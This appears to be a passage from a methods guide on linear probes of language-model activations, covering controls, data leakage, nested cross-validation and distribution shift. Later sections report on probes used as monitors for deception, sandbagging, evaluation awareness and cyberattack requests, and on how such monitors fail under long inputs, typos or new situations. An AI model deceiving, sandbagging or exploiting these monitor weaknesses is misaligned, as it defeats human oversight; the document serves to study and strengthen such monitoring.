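Another control uses a copy of the transformer with random weights. An untrained transformer still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can use them to memorise words. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) compares trained and untrained versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 17 datasets about grammar and meaning, after removing test items that a probe could classify by remembering the same item from training. In 11 of the datasets, the untrained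 versions lost more accuracy than the trained ones. On one task, which divides sentences into phrases, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 25% of its original value with untrained BERT and by 12% with trained BERT.

After this filtering, ordinary probes showed a clear advantage for trained models. Ray Choudhury and Kalra therefore argue that description-length probes aren't inherently better than ordinary ones, and that biased test data explain much of the problem description-length probes address.

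If a classifier is much more accurate on a trained model's activations than on an untrained model's, training made the labels easier to predict. But training also helps a transformer represent topic, style and source, so this control can't rule out that the classifier relies on them.

An easier check is to train a probe on the embedding layer, where the transformer hasn't yet combined any words. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to distinguish positive from negative adjectives in short templates. None of the test adjectives appeared in training, yet accuracy was already 100% at the embedding layer, because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The result is therefore not evidence about what the later layers compute.

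Leung then changed the label to the sentiment of the whole phrase, so that "not terrible" counted as positive. Neither the adjective nor the negation predicts this label on its own. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100% by layer 8, so single words couldn't explain the later score.

For the adjectives, selectivity against shuffled labels peaked at 0.73. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, the probe trained on shuffled labels must have been right at most 27% of the time, far below chance. With only 48 test prompts, a single shuffle is too noisy a baseline, and averaging over many shuffles would be better.

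The embedding check works only if the researcher pools over tokens, as Leung did. If the probe uses the final full stop of each statement, the full stop's embedding is practically the same for every statement, so accuracy will be at chance however revealing the other words are. Passing the check also doesn't rule out nuisance features that depend on combinations of words, such as whether a city and a country belong together.

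### Random directions and random projections

A probe's direction should separate the classes better than a random direction does. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) looked for a direction that indicates whether a model is being tested or used by an ordinary person. They averaged the activation differences over 16 pairs of prompts and used the result to distinguish prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real conversations in WildChat. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, so Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

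The average AUROC for random directions would be 0.5 however different the classes were, because reversing a direction changes an AUROC of $A$ to $1-A$ and both orientations are equally likely. The spread around 0.5 is more informative, but in thousands of dimensions it can be small even for a severe confound. In the website example, where the class means are 10.4 standard deviations apart, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55. The control therefore can't show whether the direction detects evaluation or some other difference between MASK and WildChat.

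Random directions were a more useful control in another part of the study, where Heidari and colleagues correlated the probe's scores with how strongly the model's written reasoning suggested that it was being tested. The largest correlation at any layer was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. Random directions reached 0.134 in the same model and did better than the probe in four of the six models. The correlation of 0.188 might have looked meaningful without this comparison.

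An arbitrary direction is often too weak a control, because a probe's direction may capture much more of the variance. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) therefore adds controls that use random directions whose variance is within 20% of the probe direction's. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also uses the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Both studies use these controls when they alter a model's activations.

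The researcher can also train a new probe on a random projection of the activations to $k$ dimensions. If a high training score came only from having more dimensions than texts, it should fall towards chance when $k$ is far below the number of texts $n$. A score that comes from a large difference between the classes falls less. In the website example, the best possible accuracy is 64% with 20 random dimensions and 90% with 256. As before, the difference between the classes may come from the website.

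### Matched pairs

Matched pairs control for nuisance features. The researcher writes two versions of each text that differ only in the intended property, keeps both in the same split, and counts how often the probe gives the version with the property the higher score. Features that are the same within each pair, such as topic or source, can't explain the probe's success.

A probe can still separate matched prompts by the wording that was changed to create each pair. Heidari and colleagues' pairs share a task but describe the reader as either a real user or an AI evaluator, so a probe trained on them might detect words like "evaluator". Testing it on MASK and WildChat checks for this, but those prompts aren't matched, so differences in source could also separate the classes. Testing on new matched pairs with different wording would avoid both problems.

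Matching can also fail if the researcher creates the classes by fine-tuning, meaning further training, of the transformer. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, with the same settings. Probes distinguished the two copies' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in all five model types. The result passed several controls:

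| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | AUROC 0.495–0.500 |
| Response length alone | AUROC 0.487–0.522 |
| Texts matched for length | AUROC fell by at most 0.0032 |
| Same question never in both training and test texts | AUROC fell by at most 0.0192 |

Zolfaghari then fine-tuned two more copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes distinguished these two copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Any two fine-tuned copies may therefore be almost perfectly separable, whatever they learned.

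Zolfaghari argues that this fingerprint is largely distinct from the honesty signal because the two directions are nearly perpendicular. But each fine-tuning run may leave its own fingerprint, in which case two fingerprints would also be nearly perpendicular. A better test would be to train several honest and several dishonest copies, then evaluate the probe on copies not used to train it.

### Excess Separability

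Braun combines several of these controls to detect contamination, which occurs when a language model was trained on a benchmark's questions. Braun uses a probe to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions that the model wasn't trained on. The two sets should be indistinguishable from their text alone. The probe's inputs are activations from before the answer, so they can't reflect the model's processing of the correct answer.

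The nuisance baseline is a ridge probe trained on four declared sets of features:

- averaged token embeddings
- sequences of three to five characters
- surface statistics such as length and the share of digits
- how likely each text is under an unrelated language model

The excess separability at layer $\ell$ is the probe's balanced accuracy minus that of the baseline:

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\text{nuisance}}$$

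Testing for contamination with this difference can give false alarms when the baseline has too many features. In simulations with no contamination and $d = 96$, Braun's test based on the largest $\Delta_\ell$ gave a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 nuisance features and 99% of the time with 1,200. With more features and the same number of texts, the baseline estimates its direction less accurately and scores lower, so the probe appears to have an advantage.

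Braun therefore reports $\Delta_\ell$ but tests how accuracy changes with depth:

$$T = \sum_\ell c_\ell\,\big(\mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}^{\text{placebo}}_\ell\big), \qquad \sum_\ell c_\ell = 0$$

Because the weights $c_\ell$ sum to zero, subtracting the same nuisance score from every layer has no effect. The placebo accuracies, which come from probes that distinguish two groups of reference questions with different surface features, estimate how accuracy would change with depth if there were no contamination.

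Braun computes a $p$-value by repeatedly shuffling the labels and refitting the probe after each shuffle. Keeping the probe fixed and resampling only the test items would miss the variation from training. In the simulations, doing so gave false positives in up to 9% of cases, compared with about 2% for refitting. Refitting is fast here because ridge regression's held-out predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels. For one layer with 1,000 items per set, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for training every probe from scratch.

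The strongest real test used models with 1.4 billion parameters whose training data included a random subset of the questions in PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical reasoning. The remaining questions were the reference set. The nuisance baseline scored between 0.508 and 0.515, so the two sets were barely distinguishable from the text alone.

One of four tests gave $p = 0.0075$, but the shuffle procedure took no account of error in the placebo baseline, which is an estimate. When Braun re-estimated the baseline with eight different splits, it varied more than the shuffled scores did. Including that variation raised the $p$-value to 0.0745.

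| Copies of each question in training | Text given to the model | $p$, baseline treated as exact | Baseline's standard deviation ÷ that of shuffled scores | $p$, baseline's variation included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

If one standard deviation is 1.31 times the other, adding the two variances gives a total standard deviation $\sqrt{1+1.31^2} \approx 1.65$ times the smaller one, so a result 2.4 standard deviations above chance becomes only 1.5 above. This assumes that the two sources of variation are independent and roughly normal, which Braun acknowledges is an approximation.

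The small $p$-value was also suspicious because it occurred with 7 copies but not with 50, although more copies should leave a stronger trace, and because the effect had the opposite sign when the model received only the question. Braun concludes that none of the tests shows contamination.

The same problem affects simpler comparisons. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and a text-only baseline has 0.86, each with an independent standard error of 0.02, the difference of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.028. The difference is therefore only 1.4 standard errors above zero, even though the probe's AUROC is far above chance.

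### Repeating the PCA step

A control probe must have the same capacity to fit labels as the real probe. A probe on 20 principal components fits random labels much less closely than one on all 4,096 dimensions, so if the real probe uses PCA, running the shuffled-label control without it would greatly exaggerate how much the real probe can overfit.

PCA ignores labels, so shuffling the labels on the same training texts doesn't change the components. Anything chosen using the labels, such as $k$, the penalty or the layer, must be chosen again after each shuffle. A control that uses an untrained model or another layer needs new components because the activations are different. Hong and Quan used 128 components in both their main probe and their control, but they computed the control's components from real-image activations only, while the main probe also used black-image activations. Shuffling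 labels across both kinds of activations would have matched the main experiment more closely.

A control that uses random directions can give opposite results depending on the space the directions are drawn from. In the website example, random directions in all 4,096 dimensions have an AUROC close to 0.5. Within the first two principal components, which contain most of the difference between the websites, nearly nine in ten random directions have an AUROC above 0.9 or below 0.1.

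| Control | Spurious separability it can detect | Same PCA step as the real probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, training score | Fitting chance patterns | Yes |
| Shuffled labels, held-out score | Leakage | Yes |
| Permutation test | A score that chance could explain | Yes |
| Shuffling within groups | A known nuisance feature that defines the groups | Yes |
| Control task | Memorising words or other repeated units | Yes |
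| Description length | Memorising, or fitting patterns that take many labels to learn | Yes |
| Text-only baseline | The surface features it includes | No, it doesn't use activations |
| Untrained model | Features available without training | Yes, with new components |
| Embedding layer | Cues from single words | Yes, with new components |
| Random directions | A direction no better than an arbitrary one | Yes, drawn within the components kept |
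| Random projection | A training score that depends on excess dimensions | No, it replaces PCA with the same $k$ |
| Matched test pairs | Any feature that is the same within each pair | Yes, reusing the fitted components |
| Extra copies fine-tuned on unrelated data | Traces of the fine-tuning process | Yes, with new components |

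## Data splits, leakage and sampling error

A probe's score can be wrong even when the probe detects the intended property. Leakage occurs when information from the test texts influences how the probe is trained or selected, and it usually makes the score too high. Sampling error can make the score too high or too low, because a few hundred test texts give only a rough estimate of performance.

### Copies and shared questions

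The worst leaks occur when test texts have near-copies in the training set. Suppose a researcher has 400 texts in 200 nearly identical pairs, labels each pair by tossing a coin, and runs five-fold cross-validation. With $d = 4{,}096$, a lightly penalised probe can fit every training label. About 80% of the test texts have their near-copy in the training folds, so the probe gets those right, along with half of the rest. Measured accuracy is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 90\%$, although no probe could beat 50% on new texts.

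Shuffling the labels text by text wouldn't expose this leak, because the twins would get unrelated labels and accuracy would fall to about 50%, just as it would without a leak. The researcher would have to shuffle whole pairs to detect it.

The usual remedy is a grouped split, which puts all texts that share a question, template or origin in the same fold. Zolfaghari grouped texts by question when comparing models fine-tuned on correct and incorrect answers, and AUROC hardly changed. Each question occurred once with each label, so recognising a question didn't reveal the label, and a small change was likely.

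Activations can also contain duplicates when the researcher hasn't noticed any among the texts. Zolfaghari's control probe, which distinguished two models fine-tuned on unrelated data, at first had an AUROC suspiciously close to 1. Some averaged activations were bit-for-bit identical, which can happen with short or templated responses. Ordinary cross-validation had put identical activations in both training and test folds. When Zolfaghari kept each cluster of duplicates in one fold, the AUROC stayed almost as high, so the leak wasn't the main reason for the high score.

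### Ten statements about India

Shared content can also push a score below chance. This probably happened in Marks's experiments on XOR features, where some probes got well under 50% of held-out statements right. Marks trained on a random 2,400 of the dataset's 3,000 statements about cities. With more dimensions ($d = 5{,}120$) than training statements, a probe could fit almost any labels, including by learning which countries had more true statements in the training set.

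Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false. Eight go into the training set and two into the test set, and the probe learns only to give every statement about India the label most common among those eight.

| Training statements | Test statements | Probability | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 true, 4 false | 1 true, 1 false | 5/9 | 50% |
| 5 true, 3 false | 2 false | 2/9 | 0% |
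| 3 true, 5 false | 2 true | 2/9 | 0% |

The average accuracy is 28%. Because the total is fixed at five true and five false statements, every extra true statement in training leaves one fewer for the test set. Accuracy far below 50% therefore doesn't always mean that a probe has learned a feature that reverses on the test data. Marks reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs built from randomly generated text to check that a larger dataset didn't produce such low scores.

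Putting all ten statements about India in the same fold solves the problem, because the probe then learns nothing about India that could distort its test predictions. Splitting each country's statements in exactly the same proportions also removes the imbalance, but then every country appears in the training data.

The same effect occurs without any shared content in leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on each text in turn after training on all the others. Removing a positive text leaves slightly fewer positives in training, so a probe that has learned little except the proportion of positives gives that text a slightly lower score than it would give a negative one. In simulations with random features and labels, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found that ridge logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23 instead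 of 0.5. A useless rule that outputs minus the average training label had an AUROC of exactly 1.

Their correction drops one random training text from the class opposite to the held-out text's, so that every training set has the same class balance. On 49 real datasets, this raised the median AUROC of ridge logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. When the classifier received only the first two principal components, the median rose only from 0.73 to 0.77, but the lower quartile rose from 0.06 to 0.54. A researcher using uncorrected leave-one-out could easily have concluded that PCA had made the classifier much worse.

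### Choosing features by label before splitting

Before splitting the data, some researchers pick the coordinates, attention heads or sparse autoencoder features that best separate the classes, so the test labels influence the probe. Genetics had this problem long before probing did, with datasets of a similar shape.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two cancer datasets, one with 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes, the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. They selected genes one at a time for a linear discriminant, and compared cross-validation done after the selection with cross-validation that repeated the selection inside every fold.

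| Data | Error, genes chosen before splitting | Error, genes chosen inside each fold |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon, shuffled labels | nearly 0% | 40–45% |

The last row comes from a different classifier, a support vector machine using 128 genes. Its result is the most worrying because the labels contained no information. Among 2,000 genes, enough will match any set of 62 labels by chance, and these genes match the test labels as well as the training labels because the researcher used both sets to choose them.

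Partial least squares needs the same care, because it also uses the labels.

### Sampling error and the best of 40 layers

Choosing the layer or $k$ by its test score is a milder form of the same mistake. How much it matters depends on the sampling error. If a probe's true accuracy is $p$, the accuracy measured on $m$ independent test texts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

With an accuracy of $p = 0.8$ on $m = 100$ test texts, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval is about ±8 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many test texts.

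The formula applies to independent texts. If the 100 texts are 20 questions in five wordings each, and the probe gets all five wordings of a question right or wrong together, the effective sample size is only 20 and the interval widens to about ±18 points. Bootstrap resampling, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test set, should therefore keep all five wordings of a question together. None of these intervals include the variation from training the probe on a different sample.

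Now suppose the transformer has 40 layers, and a probe on any layer has a true accuracy of 80%. The researcher tests all 40 and reports the highest score. If the errors were independent, that score would on average be about 2.2 standard errors too high. But the layers share test texts and have similar activations, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between every pair of layers were 0.8, the average excess would be about one standard error.

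| Test texts | 95% interval for one layer | Average best score, independent errors | Average best score, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72–88% | 88% | 84% |
| 400 | 76–84% | 84% | 82% |
| 1,600 | 78–82% | 82% | 81% |

If labels were assigned by coin toss and accuracy were measured on 100 test texts, the best layer's accuracy would average 61% with errors independent across layers and 55% with correlated errors. These overestimates of 11 and 5 points are small compared with those caused by duplicated texts, but they are as large as many of the effects that probing studies report.

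Searching over more settings makes the bias worse. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, created datasets with 40 samples, 6,000 features and no difference between the classes. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and estimated the error from the same folds. The true error was 50%, but the estimate was below 30% in 18.5% of datasets for one kind of classifier and 38% for the other.

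Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, tried 124 variants of classifiers on real gene data with shuffled labels. The lowest error among these variants had a median of 31% on colon cancer data and 41% on prostate cancer data. If this was the usual colon dataset, with 40 tumours among 62 samples, the 31% is only a little below the 35% error from always answering "tumour".

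Comparing two probes on the same texts calls for a paired test, because only the texts on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If one probe alone is right on 9 of 100 texts and the other alone is right on 3, the first probe's accuracy is 6 percentage points higher. An exact test gives $p = 0.15$, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Standardisation and PCA on all the data

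Researchers often standardise the activations or compute principal components before splitting the data, reasoning that neither step uses the labels. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, found that of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated prediction, seven had preprocessed the whole dataset before splitting it, one of them with PCA. A leading statistics textbook also described such steps as safe.

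Fitting preprocessing such as PCA on data that includes the test texts isn't always safe, because it then treats them differently from new texts. For example, suppose 500 activations are pure noise in 4,096 dimensions. Their first 20 principal components capture, on average, about 7% of the squared length of an activation among the 500, but only 0.5% of a new activation's. If some of the 500 come from test texts, their projections resemble those of the training texts more than those of texts the probe is later used on.

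The resulting bias can have either sign. In their main simulation, Moscovich and Rosset selected the features with the highest variance across all the data, then fitted a linear regression. Validation error was higher than the true error, and for some sample sizes it made a useful model look worse than always predicting zero.

They also prove that the bias vanishes as $n$ grows with $d$ fixed, but approaches $d/n$ when $n$ is fixed and $d$ grows. In the second case, which is the worrying one for probes, the bias is still only about $1/n$ of the variance of the labels, or 1% with 100 samples, because that variance is itself about $d$ in their model.

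*A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation* (Hornung, Bernau and colleagues, 2015) uses real biological data to compare error estimates when preprocessing is done before cross-validation with those when it is done inside each fold.

| Step done before splitting | Datasets | Average understatement of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing 5–20 features by label | 4 | 40–61% |
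| PCA, keeping 2–15 components | 20 | 0–11% |
| Normalisation of gene measurements | 12 | less than 1% |

If the true error is 20%, understating it by 10% gives an estimate of 18%, while understating it by 60% gives 8%. PCA had a much stronger effect on some datasets than on average, and Hornung and colleagues recommend refitting it in every fold. Part of the PCA effect may not be leakage, because refitting estimates the components from fewer samples, which can make the classifier slightly worse. The datasets used to test PCA had at most 121 samples, so the bias is probably smaller for a probe trained on thousands of texts.

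For a ridge probe, the leak comes entirely from discarding components, because keeping all of them gives the same scores as using no PCA. Computing components from a separate unlabelled corpus is also fine if that corpus contains no test texts or near-copies of them.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation avoids these leaks by putting every choice inside the training data. The outer folds measure performance, and the inner folds choose the settings. For a probe with PCA, the steps are:

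1. Put texts that share a question, template or near-copy into one group. Divide the groups into five outer folds with similar class balance.
2. Set one outer fold aside as the test set.
3. Divide the remaining groups into five inner folds.
4. Set one inner fold aside. At each layer, compute the averages, standard deviations and principal components from the other four. Train a probe on those four for every combination of $k$ and ridge penalty, and score it on the fold set aside. Repeat this for each inner fold.
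5. Choose the layer, $k$ and penalty with the best average inner score.
6. Recompute the standardisation and PCA on all five inner folds, and train a new probe with the chosen settings.
7. Apply the stored standardisation, components and probe to the outer test fold, and record the score.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for the other outer folds, and average the five scores.

Any feature selection that uses the labels belongs in steps 4 and 6. It is best to compute AUROC separately in each outer fold, because the five probes' scores may be on different scales.

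The average over the outer folds describes the whole procedure, and the selected layer may well differ between folds. To build the final detector, the researcher runs steps 3 to 6 once on all the texts. The procedure is computationally practical for linear probes. With 40 layers, step 4 needs 1,000 decompositions in total, and each one can be reused for every $k$ and every penalty. In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation removed nearly all of the bias.

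In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied when a model reaches a decision. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation, reasoned in writing, and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. They used linear probes to predict the decision from activations before and after the reasoning. They probed every second layer, trained on 70% of the examples, and chose the layer using only those examples (nested layer selection).

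Before the reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.664 ± 0.034, compared with 0.631 ± 0.053 for a classifier that saw only the text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. Mendi and Bent sensibly treat the earlier gap of 0.033 as little evidence of an early decision. If they had picked the best layer by its test score, that selection alone could have produced a gap of this size. The ± values are probably standard deviations over ten random splits of the same 196 examples. These splits overlap, so the values don't show how much the result would vary with new conversations.

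### Ten positive examples or fewer

Nested cross-validation needs enough examples of both classes in every fold. Someone looking for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary texts and only a handful of positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this situation with probes for spam emails on Gemma-2-9B and for dishonest answers on Llama-3.3-70B. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added every available negative example, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty.

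The table shows the effect of the extra negatives, averaged over the five best of 13 kinds of probe. Recall (the share of positives caught) is measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
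| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages (probe trained on emails) | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Spam text messages (probe trained on emails) | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

Extra negatives clearly help when positives are very scarce and the test texts resemble the training texts. On text messages, they lowered recall.

Adding negatives improves a difference-of-means probe only up to a limit. With $n_+$ positives, $n_-$ negatives and equal noise in both classes, the noise variance of the direction is proportional to $1/n_+ + 1/n_-$. Starting from five of each, adding unlimited negatives halves this variance, the same reduction as increasing both classes to ten. Logistic regression may gain more, because it can also use the negatives to estimate which directions vary for reasons unrelated to the label.

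Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails based on the real positives. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real positives did. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold with generated emails made most probes worse, perhaps because the probes began to fit the style of those emails, some of which were nearly identical to each other. Synthetic texts can also cause leakage if they end up in a different fold from the real examples they were based on, so researchers should generate them after splitting the data.

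These results probably make training a probe on scarce data look slightly easier than it is. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the probes' settings in advance to avoid using positive examples for tuning, but they apparently used test scores to pick the five best kinds of probe. Spam is also an easy concept for a modern language model, and they used only one layer of each model.

Their experiments had many more positives for testing than for training. Someone with only ten positives in total can estimate the false-alarm rate from the plentiful negatives, but can hardly measure recall. Even if all ten are held out for testing and a probe catches every one, its true recall might be only 74%, because a probe with that recall would still catch all ten about one time in twenty.

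## Probes on data unlike their training data

Even a carefully measured score applies only to texts like those in the test set. A deployed probe runs on whatever people and models write, and much of that is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data in source, format or situation. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
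|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject or source of the texts | Training on invented messages, use on medical notes |
| Length | The number of tokens | Training on short requests, use on a million tokens of code |
| Format | Wording or style, with the same content | Typing mistakes, or answers in pirate slang |
| Behaviour | The form that the property takes | Training on role-played lies, use on a model that fails a test on purpose |
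| Model | The transformer that supplies the activations | Training on a base model, use on its chat version |

Most real shifts combine several of these, so a low score on new data rarely shows which change was responsible.

A shift in the data can make a probe rank texts less accurately, which lowers AUROC, or move all the scores by the same amount, which leaves AUROC unchanged but makes the old threshold unsuitable. Suppose harmless texts score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2. About 2% of harmless texts exceed it. If a new format adds 3 to every score, about 84% of harmless texts exceed the threshold.

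### From invented messages to real ones

McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes only on messages that GPT-4o invented, then tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests to models that use software tools. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91 despite the large change in topic and style, about as high as that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters fine-tuned on the same invented messages. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model classifier, which takes far more compute to run, caught only 55%.

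Further training on just 32 real labelled texts from the same sources as the test texts improved the probe, and with more of them it outperformed the best prompted language model. The invented messages were still useful when 256 real texts were available.

GPT-4o labelled the test texts too, and McKenzie and colleagues again discarded the ambiguous ones, which made the test easier than real use in one respect. Single words also misled the probe. It classed a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

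Probes for high stakes may transfer unusually easily to new kinds of data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) compared high stakes with two other properties on Gemma-3-27B: whether a reply could injure someone, and whether it follows the user's instruction. For each property, Checkervarty collected four to six kinds of conversation, trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others. The last column shows how many examples from a mixed training set were needed to match one example of the kind being tested.

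| Property | AUROC on other kinds, generated texts | AUROC on other kinds, real texts | Mixed examples per example of the right kind, real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 | 4.7 |

The properties were about equally easy to learn from the kind of conversation the probe would be used on, with 7 to 17 examples typically giving half of the possible improvement. They differed in how well training on one kind of conversation carried over to others. An instruction-following probe needs examples of every kind it will be used on, whereas for a high-stakes probe, examples of one kind are enough for most of the others.

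### From short inputs to long ones

Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs failed badly when inputs became much longer. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short inputs for both training and setting thresholds. For the long-input test, they inserted attack requests into collections of computer code, making inputs of up to about a million tokens.

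| Probe | Missed attacks, short inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | False alarms, long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

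With the mean, a request of 100 tokens among 900,000 others contributes only about one part in 9,000 to the score.

An attention probe can give the request more weight, but its weights must sum to 1 over the whole input. Suppose the request has 100 tokens, each with the same score $q^\top x_s$, and all other tokens score 0. With 900 other tokens, the request gets half the total weight if its tokens score $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. With 900,000 others, they need to score $\ln 9{,}000 \approx 9.1$. Training on short inputs does not teach a probe to produce scores that large.

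Using the maximum token score avoids this dilution. But if each ordinary token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, 59% of ordinary 900,000-token inputs would trigger the probe.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages:

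$$f = \max_t\ \frac{\sum_{s=t-9}^{t}\alpha_s\,(v^\top x_s)}{\sum_{s=t-9}^{t}\alpha_s}$$

Here $\alpha_s$ and $v$ are the attention weights and scoring vector of an ordinary attention probe. The paper's version has ten heads and first transforms each activation with a small network. Distant tokens can't dilute a window's average, and a single odd token affects the score less than it would if the probe took a plain maximum over tokens.

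Training on long inputs worked slightly better, but took 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. Changing the pooling therefore works nearly as well with far fewer resources. Kramár and colleagues selected the design after seeing the test results, but a fall from 88% to 3% is far too large for selection to explain.

Better pooling solves only the problem of input length. No single probe design was best across the other distribution shifts tested, and the paper concludes that broad generalisation also requires varied training data.

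### Ordinary typing mistakes

Small changes of format can also make a probe less reliable. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious requests from Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token of the user's message. They then made about three small changes to each test message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or ending a question with a full stop. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

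A typo changes the activation most at the mistyped token, and most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only one token near the end of the message is the most vulnerable to typos. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss of recall from 12.0 percentage points to 0.9. Another method appends a short fixed text to the message in a separate copy of the computation, so the model's reply is unaffected, and reads the activation after that text. This reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Averaging helped less when half the words had typos, leaving a loss of 4.5 points.

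Testing on new datasets lowered the probes' performance more than adding typos did. The training texts came from 29 public datasets. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets and tested on those, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design, even without added typos. Their ordinary cross-validation did not reveal this weakness because it put texts from every dataset in both the training and test folds.

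### Deception in new situations

A deception probe has to work on behaviour unlike its training examples, because nobody has examples of every way a model might deceive. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested probes on data very different from their training data. Their main training set contains no lies. Each pair of texts has the same true statement, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They dropped the last five tokens of each statement so that it could still have ended truthfully or falsely.

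One study trained a logistic regression probe with a ridge penalty on activations from layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B and averaged the probe's scores over the tokens of each response. The same model wrote the test responses, in four situations where it sometimes deceives.

| Situation | Honest responses | Deceptive responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
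| Reporting an illegal insider trade to a manager | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Answering when the manager asks about it directly | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Failing questions on purpose (sandbagging) | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

At a threshold that flagged 1% of responses to ordinary requests, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. This range overstates how well the probe detects deception, because it also reacted to situations in which deception would be useful. Many honest responses in the four test situations scored above the threshold, including one in which an employee confessed to exaggerating a past role. A monitor with this threshold could raise many false alarms in tense but honest conversations.

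The threshold was also sensitive to the choice of layer. Two layers later, the probe still separated honest from deceptive responses reasonably well, but recall in both insider-trading tests was close to zero. Excluding responses that the grader found ambiguous also improved the results. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues assigned these responses to one class or the other, AUROC on the role-plays fell from 0.964 to 0.913. They call probes promising but not yet a robust defence against deception. Von Klinski and colleagues' later stress test supports this caution. In that test, a probe trained on similar instructions did worse than chance when true and false answers shared a prompt.

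### One deception probe or several

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used the same training method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and found much weaker transfer. With the original pair of instructions, AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On sandbagging it was 0.518, compared with 0.983 for Llama-3.3-70B. The model, the layer and the test responses differ between the two studies, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

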